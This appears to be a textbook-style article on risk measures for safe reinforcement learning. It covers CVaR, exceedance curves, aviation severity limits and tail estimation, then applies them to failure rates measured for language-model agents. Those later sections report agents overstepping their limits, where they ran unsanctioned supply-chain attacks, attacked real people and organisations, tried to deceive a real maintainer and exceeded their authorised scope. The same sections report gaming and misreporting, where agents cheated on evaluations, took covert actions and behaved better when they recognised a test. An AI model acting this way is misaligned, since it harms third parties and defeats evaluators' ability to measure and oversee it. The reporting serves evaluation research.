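| Average harm in the worst 0.1% of runs | 1 | 1,000 |

With a limit of δ = 0.5%, policy A counts as unsafe and policy B counts as safe. But B causes 100 times as much harm on average, because expected harm is the probability of harm multiplied by its severity.

Expected harm can also mislead. A third policy that dented the robot on every run would also have an expected harm of 1. If the costs are the same, an owner with a thousand robots might not care whether they lose one robot or repair a thousand dents, but an owner with only one robot probably would.

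### The average of the worst runs

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average harm in the worst stated fraction of runs. If H is the harm in a run and α is the fraction, the formula is

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(H) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_{1-\alpha}^{1} F^{-1}(u)\,du,$$

where F<sup>−1</sup>(u) is the level of harm that a share u of runs do not exceed. In other words, sort the runs from least to most harmful and average the last α of them. For policy B, the worst 1% of runs consists of the 0.1% that end in destruction and another 0.9% that do no harm. The average is 0.1 × 1,000 + 0.9 × 0 = 100.

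With α = 100%, CVaR is the expected harm, and as α shrinks it approaches the worst case. (Some authors state the confidence level instead of the fraction, so their "CVaR at 99.9%" is the average of the worst 0.1%.)

If every unsafe event has the same severity, CVaR gives no information beyond p. For example, if harm is either 0 or 1, CVaR equals p/α when p is below α, and 1 otherwise. CVaR is useful when some violations are worse than others.

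CVaR also cannot exceed the expected harm divided by α, since the worst runs cannot contain more harm than all the runs together. Limiting the average harm therefore limits the tail, but only loosely. An average of at most 25 guarantees only that the worst tenth of runs averages at most 250.

### Exceedance curves and separate limits

An exceedance curve shows more than any single number because it gives, for each level of harm x, the probability that a run causes at least that much harm.

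| Harm of at least | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 0 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.1% |
| More than 1,000 | 0 | 0 |

The reach probability p is only the first row of this table, so comparing the policies by p misses the rows where their order reverses. The area under the curve is the expected harm, which is 1% × 1 = 0.01 for policy A and 0.1% × 1,000 = 1 for policy B. The review by Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez includes a constraint on the probability that the total cost of a run exceeds a threshold. Such a constraint limits the curve at only one point.

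A curve needs a scale of harm, and people may not agree on one. For example, they may disagree about how many dents are as bad as an injury. Paternain and colleagues allow a different limit δ<sub>i</sub> for each unsafe set, which removes the need for a common scale. With limits of 2% for dents and 0.01% for destruction, policy A meets both and policy B fails the second.

The designer still has to decide which events to group into each set, and events within a set count equally. A policy can also reach every limit, so with these two limits the probability of some kind of damage can be as high as 2.01%.

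### Severity-graded limits in aviation

Aviation regulators have used limits of this kind for decades. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rule for small aeroplanes, *Equipment, systems, and installations* (2016), requires "a logical and acceptable inverse relationship" between the average probability of a failure condition and its severity. Catastrophic conditions must be "extremely improbable", hazardous ones "extremely remote" and major ones "remote".

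In its rules for large aeroplanes, the FAA defines these terms by how often it expects a failure over the life of the aircraft.

| Severity | Permitted probability | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Probable | Expected at least once in the life of each aeroplane |
| Major | Remote | Not expected in each aeroplane's life, but may happen several times across a number of aeroplanes of the type |
| Hazardous | Extremely remote | Not expected in each aeroplane's life, but may happen a few times across all aeroplanes of the type |
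| Catastrophic | Extremely improbable | Not expected in the combined life of all aeroplanes of the type |

A minor condition might cause passengers some discomfort or slightly increase the crew's workload, according to the FAA's 2022 proposal for revising these rules. *AC 25.1309-1*, an encyclopedia article about the agency's guidance, gives probabilities of less than one in 100,000 per flight hour for major conditions and less than one in a billion for catastrophic ones.

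The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that the one-in-a-billion figure comes from an overall aim of less than one accident per 10 million hours from all systems together. If a typical large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident, each is allowed a hundredth of that rate, or one in a billion per hour.

Under this division, a fleet can be expected to have catastrophes even if each condition is "improbable". Suppose a type has 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, or 90 million hours in all. A condition exactly at its limit would occur 0.09 times on average, but if all 100 conditions were at their limits, the fleet would have nine catastrophes on average.

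The FAA doesn't rely on probabilities alone. Its rule for aircraft wiring, *System safety*, also forbids any catastrophic condition that results from a single failure, however unlikely that failure is. *System Safety Assessments* (2024) tightened the FAA's rules on latent failures, which nobody detects when they occur.

Latent failures, which go unnoticed until an inspection, can make a catastrophe much more likely. Suppose an aeroplane has a main unit and a backup, each of which fails on average once in 100,000 hours, and losing both is catastrophic. If the crew check both units before every one-hour flight, and the failures are independent, the probability of losing both in one flight is one in 10 billion. If a failed backup goes unnoticed until an inspection every 1,000 hours, the backup is already broken on about 0.5% of flights. The probability of losing both then rises to about one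 in 20 million per hour, which is 50 times the limit of one in a billion.

Some failures have no usable probability. The FAA's guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), exempts certain evacuation equipment from the probability requirement because too many circumstances can lead to an evacuation. The agency instead accepts particular design features or reliability demonstrations for this equipment. A designer who cannot estimate p for some danger to a robot could similarly require a safeguard, such as a gate at the top of the stairs.

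### Severe harm is hard to measure

Grading harm by severity doesn't make rare harm easier to observe. In 500 independent test runs, policy A almost certainly dents the robot at least once, while the probability that policy B never destroys it is 0.999<sup>500</sup>, or 61%. In that case, the tester estimates that B's reach probability, expected harm and CVaR are all zero, and wrongly concludes that B is perfectly safe, although it is the more harmful policy.

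If exactly one run ends in destruction, which has a probability of 30%, both estimates are twice the true values. The estimated expected harm is 1,000/500 = 2. The worst 1% of the test is five runs, so the estimated CVaR is 1,000/5 = 200. No possible result of this test gives the correct CVaR of 100. The tester would need about 100,000 runs to estimate either quantity with a relative standard error of 10%, as many as for estimating p itself.

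Estimating the average harm can be even harder when disasters vary in severity, because a tester who has seen several may still not have seen the one that contributes most to the average.

### What researchers have found in the tail

Rockafellar and Uryasev described how to optimise CVaR in a 2000 finance paper, and Tamar, Glassner and Mannor applied it to reinforcement learning in 2015. Later algorithms limit the CVaR of a policy's safety cost instead of its average. One of them, WCSAC (2021), learns to predict the whole distribution of future cost. Most benchmark results still report only the average cost.

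Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, measured the high-cost runs that those averages hide. They trained policies on Safety-Gymnasium tasks with the usual cost limit of 25, ran each final policy 100 times, and averaged the costs of the ten highest-cost runs. They call a policy "tail-safe" if this average is also at most 25. The table shows some of their results, averaged over training runs. Their own algorithm, OQ-SAC, penalises predicted tail cost. The Lagrangian methods penalise average cost and adjust the penalty during training.

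| Task | Algorithm | Return | Average cost | Worst tenth of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal among hazards | TRPO-Lagrangian | 25.7 | 47 | 110 |
| Reach a goal among hazards | CPO | 2.9 | 19 | 139 |
| Push a box among hazards | SAC-Lagrangian | 0.0 | 8 | 76 |
| Push a box among hazards | OQ-SAC | −0.1 | 20 | 204 |
| Four-legged running below a speed limit | SAC-Lagrangian | 2,909 | 2.9 | 6.1 |
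| Two-legged running below a speed limit | OQ-SAC | 2,868 | 0 | 0 |

CPO (constrained policy optimization) met the usual limit on the first task, but the cost of its worst runs was more than five times that limit. On the box-pushing task, the worst tenth of runs had an average cost about ten times the overall average for both algorithms. Ten is the highest possible ratio, so nearly all the cost came from those runs.

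Stricter training didn't solve the problem on the goal task. Tetteh and Fleming tried four families of stronger constraints, including some aimed at the tail. As the constraints tightened, the return fell towards zero while the worst tenth stayed above about 130. In the running tasks, several methods kept the tail within the limit and still earned a high return. Training a Lagrangian method with a lower cost target was sometimes enough.

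Their explanation is that a method can control the tail only if the policy can often produce runs that are both safe and successful. Such runs were rare or absent in the navigation tasks. Adding hazards to the goal task generally made the tail worse. The worst tenth averaged 41 with one hazard, 82 with four, 177 with eight and 397 with sixteen. However, the result with two hazards did not fit this pattern, and each setting was trained only once. Methods succeeded only on running tasks, so something else about those tasks could be the cause. Each tail estimate also uses only ten runs.

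The costs in these tasks don't measure severity well either. A robot usually incurs the same cost for each step in violation, so the runs with the most such steps count as the worst. A robot that brushes a hazard for 100 steps ranks far worse than one that hits it once at full speed. CVaR can single out the worst runs only if the cost function reflects how bad they are.

### Learning from few disasters

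Training on the tail is inefficient, as testing it is, because few runs fall in the tail. An algorithm that minimises the average cost of the worst 1% of runs learns directly from only 20 runs in a batch of 2,000. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) adds a second objective, a quantile of the return, which an algorithm can improve using every run. *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replays extreme runs more often during training and fits a statistical model to the tail of the cost distribution. The paper reports that this method had significantly fewer violations during training than the methods it was compared with.

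The model comes from extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that uses moderately bad outcomes to estimate very bad ones. Choose a threshold u that a reasonable number of runs exceed. Under fairly general conditions, if u is high enough, the excess over it approximately follows a generalised Pareto distribution:

$$P(H - u > y \mid H > u) \approx \left(1 + \frac{\kappa y}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\kappa}.$$

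The scale σ sets the typical size of an excess, and the shape κ sets how slowly the probability of a large one fades. For κ between 0 and 1, the average of the worst fraction α of runs is then

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha \approx u + \frac{\sigma}{1-\kappa}\left[1 + \frac{s^\kappa - 1}{\kappa}\right], \qquad s = \frac{P(H > u)}{\alpha}.$$

Suppose a tenth of 2,000 runs exceed u, and we want to estimate the average of the worst 0.1%. The direct method averages only the two worst runs, while the curve is fitted to all 200 runs above u. But the fitted estimate depends heavily on the shape parameter κ. With σ = 10, the estimate is u + 107 if κ is 0.2 and u + 238 if κ is 0.4, and 200 runs may not be enough to distinguish these two values of κ.

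The method also assumes that disasters come from the same distribution as milder harm. This may be reasonable for losses that grow gradually with the size of a market movement, but the method would not help with policy B, which does no harm until it destroys the robot.

Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026), in *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, made this approach practical for neural network policies. In their main test, a policy traded a share to offset the risk of an option, a contract that could become very expensive for its seller if the share price jumped. They trained two policies to minimise the average of the worst 0.1% of losses, one using the worst runs directly and the other using the fitted tail.

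| Loss | Direct method | Fitted tail |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 ordinary scenarios: average | −1.31 | −1.31 |
| 100,000 ordinary scenarios: 95th percentile | 6.23 | 6.11 |
| 3,000 extreme scenarios: average | 17.49 | 10.03 |
| 3,000 extreme scenarios: 95th percentile | 49.22 | 35.46 |

In the extreme scenarios, where the option payout was in its top 0.1%, the policies differ by 7.46 on average. These scenarios are so rare that this difference changes the overall average by less than 0.01. The two policies would therefore look identical in a test that reported only the overall average.

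Pérez Mendoza and Godin caution that the result does not show that risk would fall as much under ordinary market conditions. They selected the scenarios by what happened in the market, and a policy's worst losses could occur in other scenarios.

### Whether a limit puts a price on harm

All these measures except separate limits require someone to put numbers on harm. Geibel and Wysotzki thought this was wrong for the worst harms, especially when human lives are affected. In their chemical plant example, they would limit the probability of an explosion instead of subtracting a penalty for it from the yield.

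A limit still implicitly sets how much reward to give up to avoid harm. If the plant could produce more by accepting a slightly higher risk, and its managers refuse, they give up a certain amount of yield for each explosion they avoid. Paternain and colleagues define a function that gives the best possible return for each setting of the safety limits. Its slope is the rate at which that return falls as a limit is tightened. They also prove, under mild conditions and for limits on the average number of unsafe steps, that limits and penalties lead to the same set of best trade-offs between reward and safety.

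For the delivery robot, the trade-off between steps and falls is easy to calculate. With a limit of 1%, the best policy takes the short route on 34% of deliveries and the long route on the rest. Raising the limit by 0.1 percentage points lets the robot take the short route more often, which saves 0.196 steps per delivery but adds 0.001 falls, or 196 steps saved per extra fall. A penalty of 196 for each fall would also make the two routes equally good.

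Geibel and Wysotzki's own algorithm also implies a penalty for error states. They point out that if it discounts risk and reward equally, weighting the return against the risk has the same effect as adding a penalty for each error state, equal to 1 divided by the weight on the return. In their grid world, the algorithm stopped at a weight of 0.64, which corresponds to a penalty of about 1.6, compared with a reward of 1 for reaching a goal.

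The sacrifice described in the reply is real, and knowing its size can be useful. Suppose the limit in a second building adds 2,000 steps per avoided fall, and the robots make equally many deliveries in both buildings. Tightening the first building's limit by 0.1 percentage points and loosening the second's by the same amount would save about 1.8 steps per pair of deliveries without changing the total number of falls. A company would miss this saving if it never calculated how many steps each limit adds per avoided fall.

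But the number of steps saved per additional fall allowed doesn't show how serious the designer thinks a fall is. For the delivery robot, it is 196 at a limit of 0.6% and also at 1.9%, although a designer who chose 0.6% is clearly more cautious. At a limit of 5%, it is zero even if the designer thinks falls are serious, because the robot can already take the short route every time. The number depends on the routes in the building, so a quicker safe route would lower it without making a fall any less serious.

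Geibel and Wysotzki are also right that the choice between limiting p and penalizing falls matters in practice. A fixed penalty of 250 for a fall keeps the robot on the long route, but if deliveries become more urgent and the penalty for each step doubles, the robot switches to the short route and p rises from 0.50% to 1.96%. With a limit of 1%, p would never exceed 1%, however urgent the deliveries became.

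A designer who limits the probability of reaching unsafe states doesn't have to choose a penalty for them in advance or let a penalty determine the risk, but still has to give something up for safety. If the unsafe set includes both minor and severe events, a single limit also implies the same penalty for all of them, which is a good reason to use separate limits.

### Averages over starting states

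An average over runs can also hide who or what bears the risk. On the short route, the robot falls with probability 1.96% if it starts in the corridor and 11.8% if it starts at the edge of the stairs. If 99% of its runs start in the corridor and 1% at the edge, the average is 2.06%. That average would meet a limit of 2.5%, even though a robot that starts at the edge is about six times as likely to fall as one that starts in the corridor.

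Geibel and Wysotzki apply the limit to every starting state. This has the opposite weakness, because a starting state that almost never occurs can make the whole policy fail the limit.

Considering the failure probability separately for different starting states is more informative. *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes how to find the set of starting states from which the failure probability is below a limit. With a limit of 2%, that set contains the corridor but not the edge, so the owner knows not to switch the robot on at the top of the stairs. *Reachability Verification Based Reliability Assessment for Deep Reinforcement Learning Controlled Robotics* (2022) similarly divides the possible starting states into groups to estimate a controller's reliability.

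### Averages over buildings

The same problem arises when a company uses a policy in many places. Two fleets of robots, each with one robot in each of 1,000 buildings, could both fail in 1% of runs. In the first fleet, every run has a 1% probability of failure, whatever happened before. In the second, 1% of the buildings have a layout in which the robot always fails, and it never fails anywhere else.

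| After 100 runs in each building | Same risk everywhere | A few bad buildings |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that a given building has had any failure | 63% | 1% |
| Average number of failures in the whole fleet | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Buildings with at least one failure | About 634 | About 10 |
| Failures in each of those buildings | Between 1 and 2 on average | 100 |

Let p<sub>b</sub> be the probability of failure per run in building b, and let p̄ be its average over buildings. The probability that a randomly chosen building has no failure in n runs is the average of (1 − p<sub>b</sub>)<sup>n</sup>, which is at least (1 − p̄)<sup>n</sup>. For the same p̄, differences between buildings therefore make it less likely that a randomly chosen building has any failure, but more likely that one building has repeated failures.

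Which fleet is better depends on what the company can do about the failures. One test run in each building identifies every bad robot in the second fleet, and removing them reduces p to zero. The first fleet has no distinct group of bad robots to remove. If nobody runs the tests, however, all the harm in the second fleet falls on the people in ten buildings, which the fleet-wide average of 1% does not show.

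### Copies that fail together

Failures can also happen at the same time. Copies of one policy have the same training and usually the same neural network, so a situation that makes one copy fail may make all of them fail. Suppose 1,000 robots each have a 0.1% probability of failing on a given day. If they fail independently, one robot fails per day on average, and the worst 0.1% of days average about six failures. If instead a shared fault makes every robot fail on one day in a thousand, the average is still one failure per day, but the worst 0.1% of days have 1,000 failures.

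Each robot's p and the fleet's expected number of failures are the same whether the robots fail separately or simultaneously. The difference appears only if the designer applies CVaR or an exceedance curve to the whole fleet rather than to one robot. It matters most when simultaneous failures do more harm than separate ones. For example, a hospital that can manage for a day without one delivery robot may not manage without all of them.

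Shared faults also undermine backups. A robot and its backup that each fail in one run in 100,000 will both fail in one run in 10 billion if their failures are independent. If 1% of the robot's failures have a cause that also disables the backup, both will fail in about one run in 10 million, a thousand times as often. A second copy of the same policy is a particularly poor backup because it will usually choose the same wrong action in the same state. In aviation, the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* treats common-cause failures as a separate subject.

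A company can limit the damage from a shared fault by introducing changes gradually. Suppose a software update raises the probability of a fall to 10% per delivery, and each robot makes 20 deliveries a day. If all 1,000 robots receive the update at once, there are about 2,000 falls on the first day. If ten robots receive it first, there are about 20, which is plenty to reveal the problem. (This works for faults that appear quickly, and not for one that waits for a rare event.)

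### When conditions change after deployment

A reach probability applies to one policy in one environment. Even if the policy stays the same, p can change when the robot moves to new buildings, the season changes or people start to behave differently around it.

Sometimes only the mix of situations changes. If 30% of the robot's runs start at the edge of the stairs instead of 1%, its average p on the short route rises from 2.06% to 4.9%. As with the icy roads, an evaluator can calculate the new average without new tests only if they have separate figures for the two situations.

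Such a change affects the two fleets differently. Suppose the company expands to a city where 5% of the buildings have the bad layout. The second fleet would fail in 5% of runs in the new buildings, while a fleet with the same 1% risk in every building would still fail in 1%. The original 1% figure was correct for both fleets, but for the second it depended on how common the bad layout was as well as on the robot.

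In other cases, the transition probabilities themselves change, as when somebody polishes the floor. A worst-case calculation over a range of probabilities covers such a change if the new probabilities stay within the range. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez describe robust Markov decision processes, which are used to look for the policy that does best in the worst case over such a range. One way to train such a policy is to train it against a second policy that controls the environment to make the first do badly. This works well only if the two are roughly equal in ability.

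Monitoring can reveal a change that nobody anticipated, but averages can delay the discovery. Suppose 1,000 robots on the long route make 20 deliveries each per day. At a p of 0.50%, they fall about 100 times a day in total. If a new floor in one building makes its robot fall every time, the daily total rises to about 120. That is only two standard deviations above normal, so a manager might dismiss it as a bad day. The change is obvious at once in that building's own figures, because its robot fell on all 20 deliveries.

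## Failure rates measured for language-model agents

Evaluators also use failure rates to judge language-model agents. In such an agent, a language model writes a command, a program carries it out, and the model receives the result and writes the next command. Developers first train the model to predict text and then train it further, partly by reinforcement learning. OpenAI changed both stages to improve the behaviour of GPT-6 Astra. The trained model is a policy, so it has a reach probability for any unsafe set that somebody can define. But nobody knows the transition probabilities of the internet or of the people who use it, so evaluators have to estimate p from test runs.

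### What the parts of the measure become

| Part | Delivery robot | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | A rule for choosing routes | The model, its settings and the software around it, including any safeguards |
| State | The robot's position | The text of the run so far, and the files, accounts and systems that the agent's commands can affect |
| Run | One delivery | One attempt at a task, until the agent finishes or uses up its allowance of steps |
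| Unsafe event | A fall | An action that breaks a rule, such as attacking a computer outside the test |
| Starting distribution | Usually the corridor, sometimes the edge | The tasks, instructions and surroundings that the evaluator chooses |
| Judge | Anyone who can see the robot | A person or another model that reads the record of the run |

Whether a language-model agent's command is unsafe can depend on its instructions, unlike whether a robot has fallen down the stairs. The same command can be part of the job in one task and an attack in another, so the state has to include what the agent has permission to do. Often the designer has not written these permissions down completely, and the judge has to decide what the instructions implied.

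The policy includes the model's safeguards as well as the model. If a company adds a filter that blocks dangerous commands, the probability of reaching an unsafe state can fall even though the model hasn't changed.

### Unrequested attacks in a simulation

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release. Agents in earlier cybersecurity tests had attacked real organisations that were not part of the test, and AISI wanted to know whether Astra would do the same. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), language models simulated the whole scenario, so the agent's actions affected nothing real. AISI instructed the agent only to complete a cybersecurity evaluation. It switched off the model's cyber classifiers, filters designed to block unauthorised attacks, to measure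 what the model would attempt without them.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports how often three OpenAI models completed a supply-chain attack, meaning an attack on software that other people rely on. GPT-6 Astra did so in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% and zero for two earlier models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5.

If AISI ran every model equally often, these percentages require at least 48 runs per model. With 48 runs, there would be 14 attacks by Astra and 3 by Sol, and the exact 95% intervals would be 17% to 44% for Astra and 1.3% to 17% for Sol. The difference of 23 percentage points would have a standard error of about 7, so it would be unlikely to be due to chance. More runs would narrow the intervals.

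The 29.2% figure depends on whether the judge counts an automated reply as permission. Astra often asked for permission before attacking and received an automated reply saying to use its best judgement. Astra sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had written in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A judge who accepted the reply as authorisation would not count those runs as unsafe, so Astra's rate would fall. The rates for Sol and GPT-5.5 would stay the same, because neither ever asked for permission.

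According to Help Net Security, AISI also tried clearer instructions that explicitly limited the agent to a list of local systems. Astra still occasionally completed an attack on a simulated target outside that list, so unclear instructions did not fully explain the attacks.

### Nineteen actions in ten runs

In July 2026, AISI tested seven models on a cybersecurity challenge in 122 runs across two simulated networks. It again switched off the cyber classifiers. It isolated the agents from its other systems but gave them real internet access to download tools, as a human attacker could.

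AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving the test and stopped the runs. Reviewers then checked all the records with automated scans and expert reading. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations, in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5, a model made by Anthropic, took 17 of these actions across nine runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

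| Model | Runs | Actions | Runs with an action | Share of runs | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 17 | 9 | 21% | 10% to 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 2 | 1 | 2.9% | 0.07% to 15% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8.0% |
| All models | 122 | 19 | 10 | 8.2% | 4.0% to 14.6% |

The 19 unsafe actions in 122 runs give an estimate of 0.156 expected unsafe actions per run. This is almost twice the share of unsafe runs because each unsafe run had 1.9 unsafe actions on average. The count depends on where a reviewer divides one action from the next. AISI says that the 19 cases were not separate incidents and came mainly from one agent's sustained activity. If a reviewer merged connected actions within each run, the total would fall, but the number of unsafe runs would still be ten.

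The overall rate of 8.2% is an average weighted by how many runs each model had, so it is not the reach probability of any one model. If Mythos 5 had done all 122 runs at its observed rate, about 26 of them would have been unsafe. The other five models had no unsafe runs, but this is weak evidence about each of them because they averaged fewer than nine runs each. Extra runs are most useful where the uncertainty is greatest, and AISI has released a tool, optstop, that distributes tests this way.

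The intervals are too narrow because they assume independent runs. One agent left public offers to collaborate, along with accounts and other material that later agents found and used. If three of the ten unsafe runs happened only because of this material, 7 of the 122 runs (5.7%) would have been unsafe had they been fully separated. But deployed agents also share the internet, so separating runs could make the estimate less realistic.

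In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code accepted into a public software project and tried to deceive a real maintainer. The attempt failed because the maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. The failure rate gives this attempt the same weight as the mildest unsafe run. Counted alone, its rate is 1 in 122, or 0.8%, with an interval from 0.02% to 4.5%. The test therefore shows that an attempt this serious is possible, but gives only a rough estimate of how often one would occur.

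If the unsafe set included only states where harm actually occurred, the measured failure rate would be zero, with a 95% upper limit of 2.4%. That rate would partly reflect other people's caution, since AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. The same agent could do more harm if less careful people reviewed its code.

### One model with four failure rates

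GPT-5.6 Sol has had at least four different failure rates in published tests. Besides the two AISI results above, Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that AISI had earlier found that every model it tested attempted to cheat in some of its cybersecurity evaluations. OpenAI also tested, without its production safeguards, whether models would exceed their permissions when facing difficult or impossible tasks.

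| Test of GPT-5.6 Sol | What counted as unsafe | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's test with difficult or impossible tasks | Going beyond the authorised target | 48% |
| AISI's cybersecurity evaluations | Attempting an out-of-scope or prohibited action to achieve the goal | 12.6% |
| AISI's simulation | Completing a supply-chain attack | 6.3% |
| AISI's test with internet access | Unsanctioned action against real people or organisations | 2.9% |

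The tests differ in both their tasks and their unsafe sets, so each of these figures estimates a different p and they do not contradict one another. A completed attack is a narrower event than any breach of scope, so we expect it to be rarer.

Which of two models appears safer can depend on the test. On OpenAI's test, Astra went beyond its target in 0% of cases, compared with 48% for Sol. In OpenAI's simulation using more than 54,000 tasks from its own coding work, Astra also received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. But in AISI's simulation, Astra was more than four times as likely as Sol to complete an attack. Astra may therefore be safer than Sol in most situations and more dangerous in a few. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* criticises OpenAI's launch announcement for leaving out the independent findings,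 although OpenAI described them in a separate document on the model.

The value of p also depends on the starting state. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari) describes an experiment in which Anthropic restarted models from one point in the record of the July attack. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of these replays, and three other models did so in 0% to 13%. These rates estimate p from a state in the middle of a run, like the delivery robot's probability of falling when it starts at the edge of the stairs. If 5% of Mythos 5's runs reached such a state, attacks from there would add 0.05 × 83%, or about 4.2 percentage points, to p from the start. The other models might reach it more or less often, so the replays alone don't give their probabilities of an attack over a full run.

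### From a small test to a million queries

A few dozen runs are enough to reveal a failure that happens 29% of the time. After release, however, a model may answer millions of queries, and some failures are too rare to appear in any affordable test. If a model fails once in a million independent queries, the probability of at least one failure in a million queries is

$$1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 63\%.$$

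A test of 1,000 queries has only a 0.1% chance of finding that failure.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) presents a method for predicting such failures from a small test. A language model's answers are random, so each query i has its own probability p<sub>i</sub> of producing the unwanted behaviour, called its elicitation probability. A tester can estimate p<sub>i</sub> by sampling many answers to the same query or, if the behaviour is one exact piece of text, by multiplying the probabilities that the model gives to each successive part of it. A query can then provide useful information even if a single answer is very unlikely to show the behaviour.

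The method converts each probability into a score,

$$\psi_i = -\ln(-\ln p_i),$$

and looks at the queries with the highest scores. Extreme value theory suggests that, far enough into the tail, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls in a straight line as the score rises. The tester fits that line to the highest scores in the test and extends it to the score that one query in a million would exceed.

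On such a line, −ln p for the riskiest query shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries rises tenfold. Suppose the highest elicitation probability is typically one in a million among 100 queries and one in 10,000 among 1,000 queries. The exponent has gone from −6 to −4, a factor of two thirds. Applying the same factor again for each tenfold increase gives this forecast:

| Number of queries | Typical highest elicitation probability |
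|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% |

A tester who collected one answer to each of the 1,000 queries would almost certainly see no failure. But a million queries would probably include one that leads to a failure in about 6.5% of answers.

Jones and colleagues found that they could forecast behaviours such as help with dangerous chemistry and power-seeking actions for up to 1,000 times as many queries as in the test. The forecast assumes that queries in use come from the same distribution as the test queries, and that the straight line continues beyond the data. It can miss a dangerous type of query that never appeared in the test. The judge must also be reliable, because false alarms that barely change a measured failure rate of 29% can far outnumber real failures when the true rate is one in a million.

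Estimating an elicitation probability by sampling also takes a lot of compute for agents, because it requires many runs of the same task and each run may contain many steps.

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) study a simpler problem. They estimate how often a small language model ranks one particular token (a word or part of a word) as the most likely to come next, when a precise rule generates its inputs at random. They chose tokens whose probabilities, measured with over 4 billion samples, were between about one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method could use only 65,536 runs of the model. With that many runs, random sampling would find even the most common of these tokens only about 0.7 times on average, so its estimate would often be zero.

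One study estimated how often a language model would rank a particular token highest. It compared importance sampling with activation extrapolation, which fits a probability distribution to the model's activations and calculates the estimate from it. Both methods were better than random sampling, and importance sampling was the best.

These results come from models with at most four layers, and a program can check the token each model chooses. An agent's unsafe action may take many steps and depend on other people's replies, so nobody can write down its input distribution in the same way.

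### When a model recognises the test

Forecasts and failure rates apply to real use only if the model behaves there as it did in the test. AISI calls simulation awareness the main limitation of its Astra results, because the model may have behaved differently after detecting signs that the environment was simulated.

Suppose a model recognises a share w of test runs as tests. If its failure rate is r<sub>1</sub> in those runs and r<sub>0</sub> in the others, the measured rate is

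$$r = w\,r_1 + (1-w)\,r_0.$$

If a model recognises 90% of the test runs as tests, never fails in those, and fails in 10% of the others, its measured failure rate is 1% when the true rate is 10%. The measured rate can also be too high. A model that recognises the same share of runs as simulated, attacks in 30% of those, and never attacks otherwise has a measured rate of 27%, but it would be harmless in use if it never mistook real situations for simulated ones.

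There is evidence that a model can look safer than it is when it recognizes that it is being tested. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, measured covert actions, such as deliberately withholding relevant information. After training intended to prevent these actions, their rate fell from 13% to 0.4% for OpenAI's o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. But the models' written reasoning sometimes mentioned that they were being tested, and the researchers found that this awareness itself reduced covert actions. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in real use.

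Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, used simulated versions of the original evaluation to test whether Mythos 5 carried out the July attack only because it classified its targets as simulated. The model often gave this reason, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from other companies. They recommend that evaluators treat unwanted behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

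This seems right for the July test in particular, because the people were real. A policy that often misclassifies real people as simulated is dangerous, whatever it would do if it classified them correctly.

### Chosen tasks and missing safeguards

The tasks in these tests are not a random sample of what users ask agents to do. In some runs of the July test, misconfigured instructions made the task look impossible within its permitted scope. According to OpenAI, the instructions named the in-scope networks and several out-of-scope systems but did not explain how the agents could use the internet. AISI thinks that near-impossible tasks push models towards breaking rules, although some agents broke rules even when they had everything they needed.

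Evaluators have good reason to choose difficult situations, because ordinary tasks would rarely produce a serious failure. AISI found past incidents useful for deciding what to test, but says that finding failures no previous model has shown is still an unsolved problem. As with the tests on icy roads, a failure rate from chosen situations has to be weighted by how often those situations occur. The tester knew how often roads were icy, but nobody has published how often an agent is in a situation where it could attack outside software.

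AISI turns off a model's safeguards to find out what the model can do and what it would attempt, which is useful because a filter might fail or somebody might find a way around it. But the configurations it tested in July were not commercially available, so their failure rates are not estimates of p for the public versions.

A rough calculation combines the missing quantities:

$$p \approx f \times r \times m,$$

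where f is the share of real tasks that resemble the test, r is the failure rate in the test, and m is the share of unsafe attempts that get past the safeguards. Suppose f is one in 10,000, r is 29.2%, and the safeguards stop 99% of attempts, so m is 1%. Then p is about 0.3 in a million, and the probability of at least one successful attempt in a million independent tasks is 25%. If the safeguards stop only 90%, it rises to 95%.

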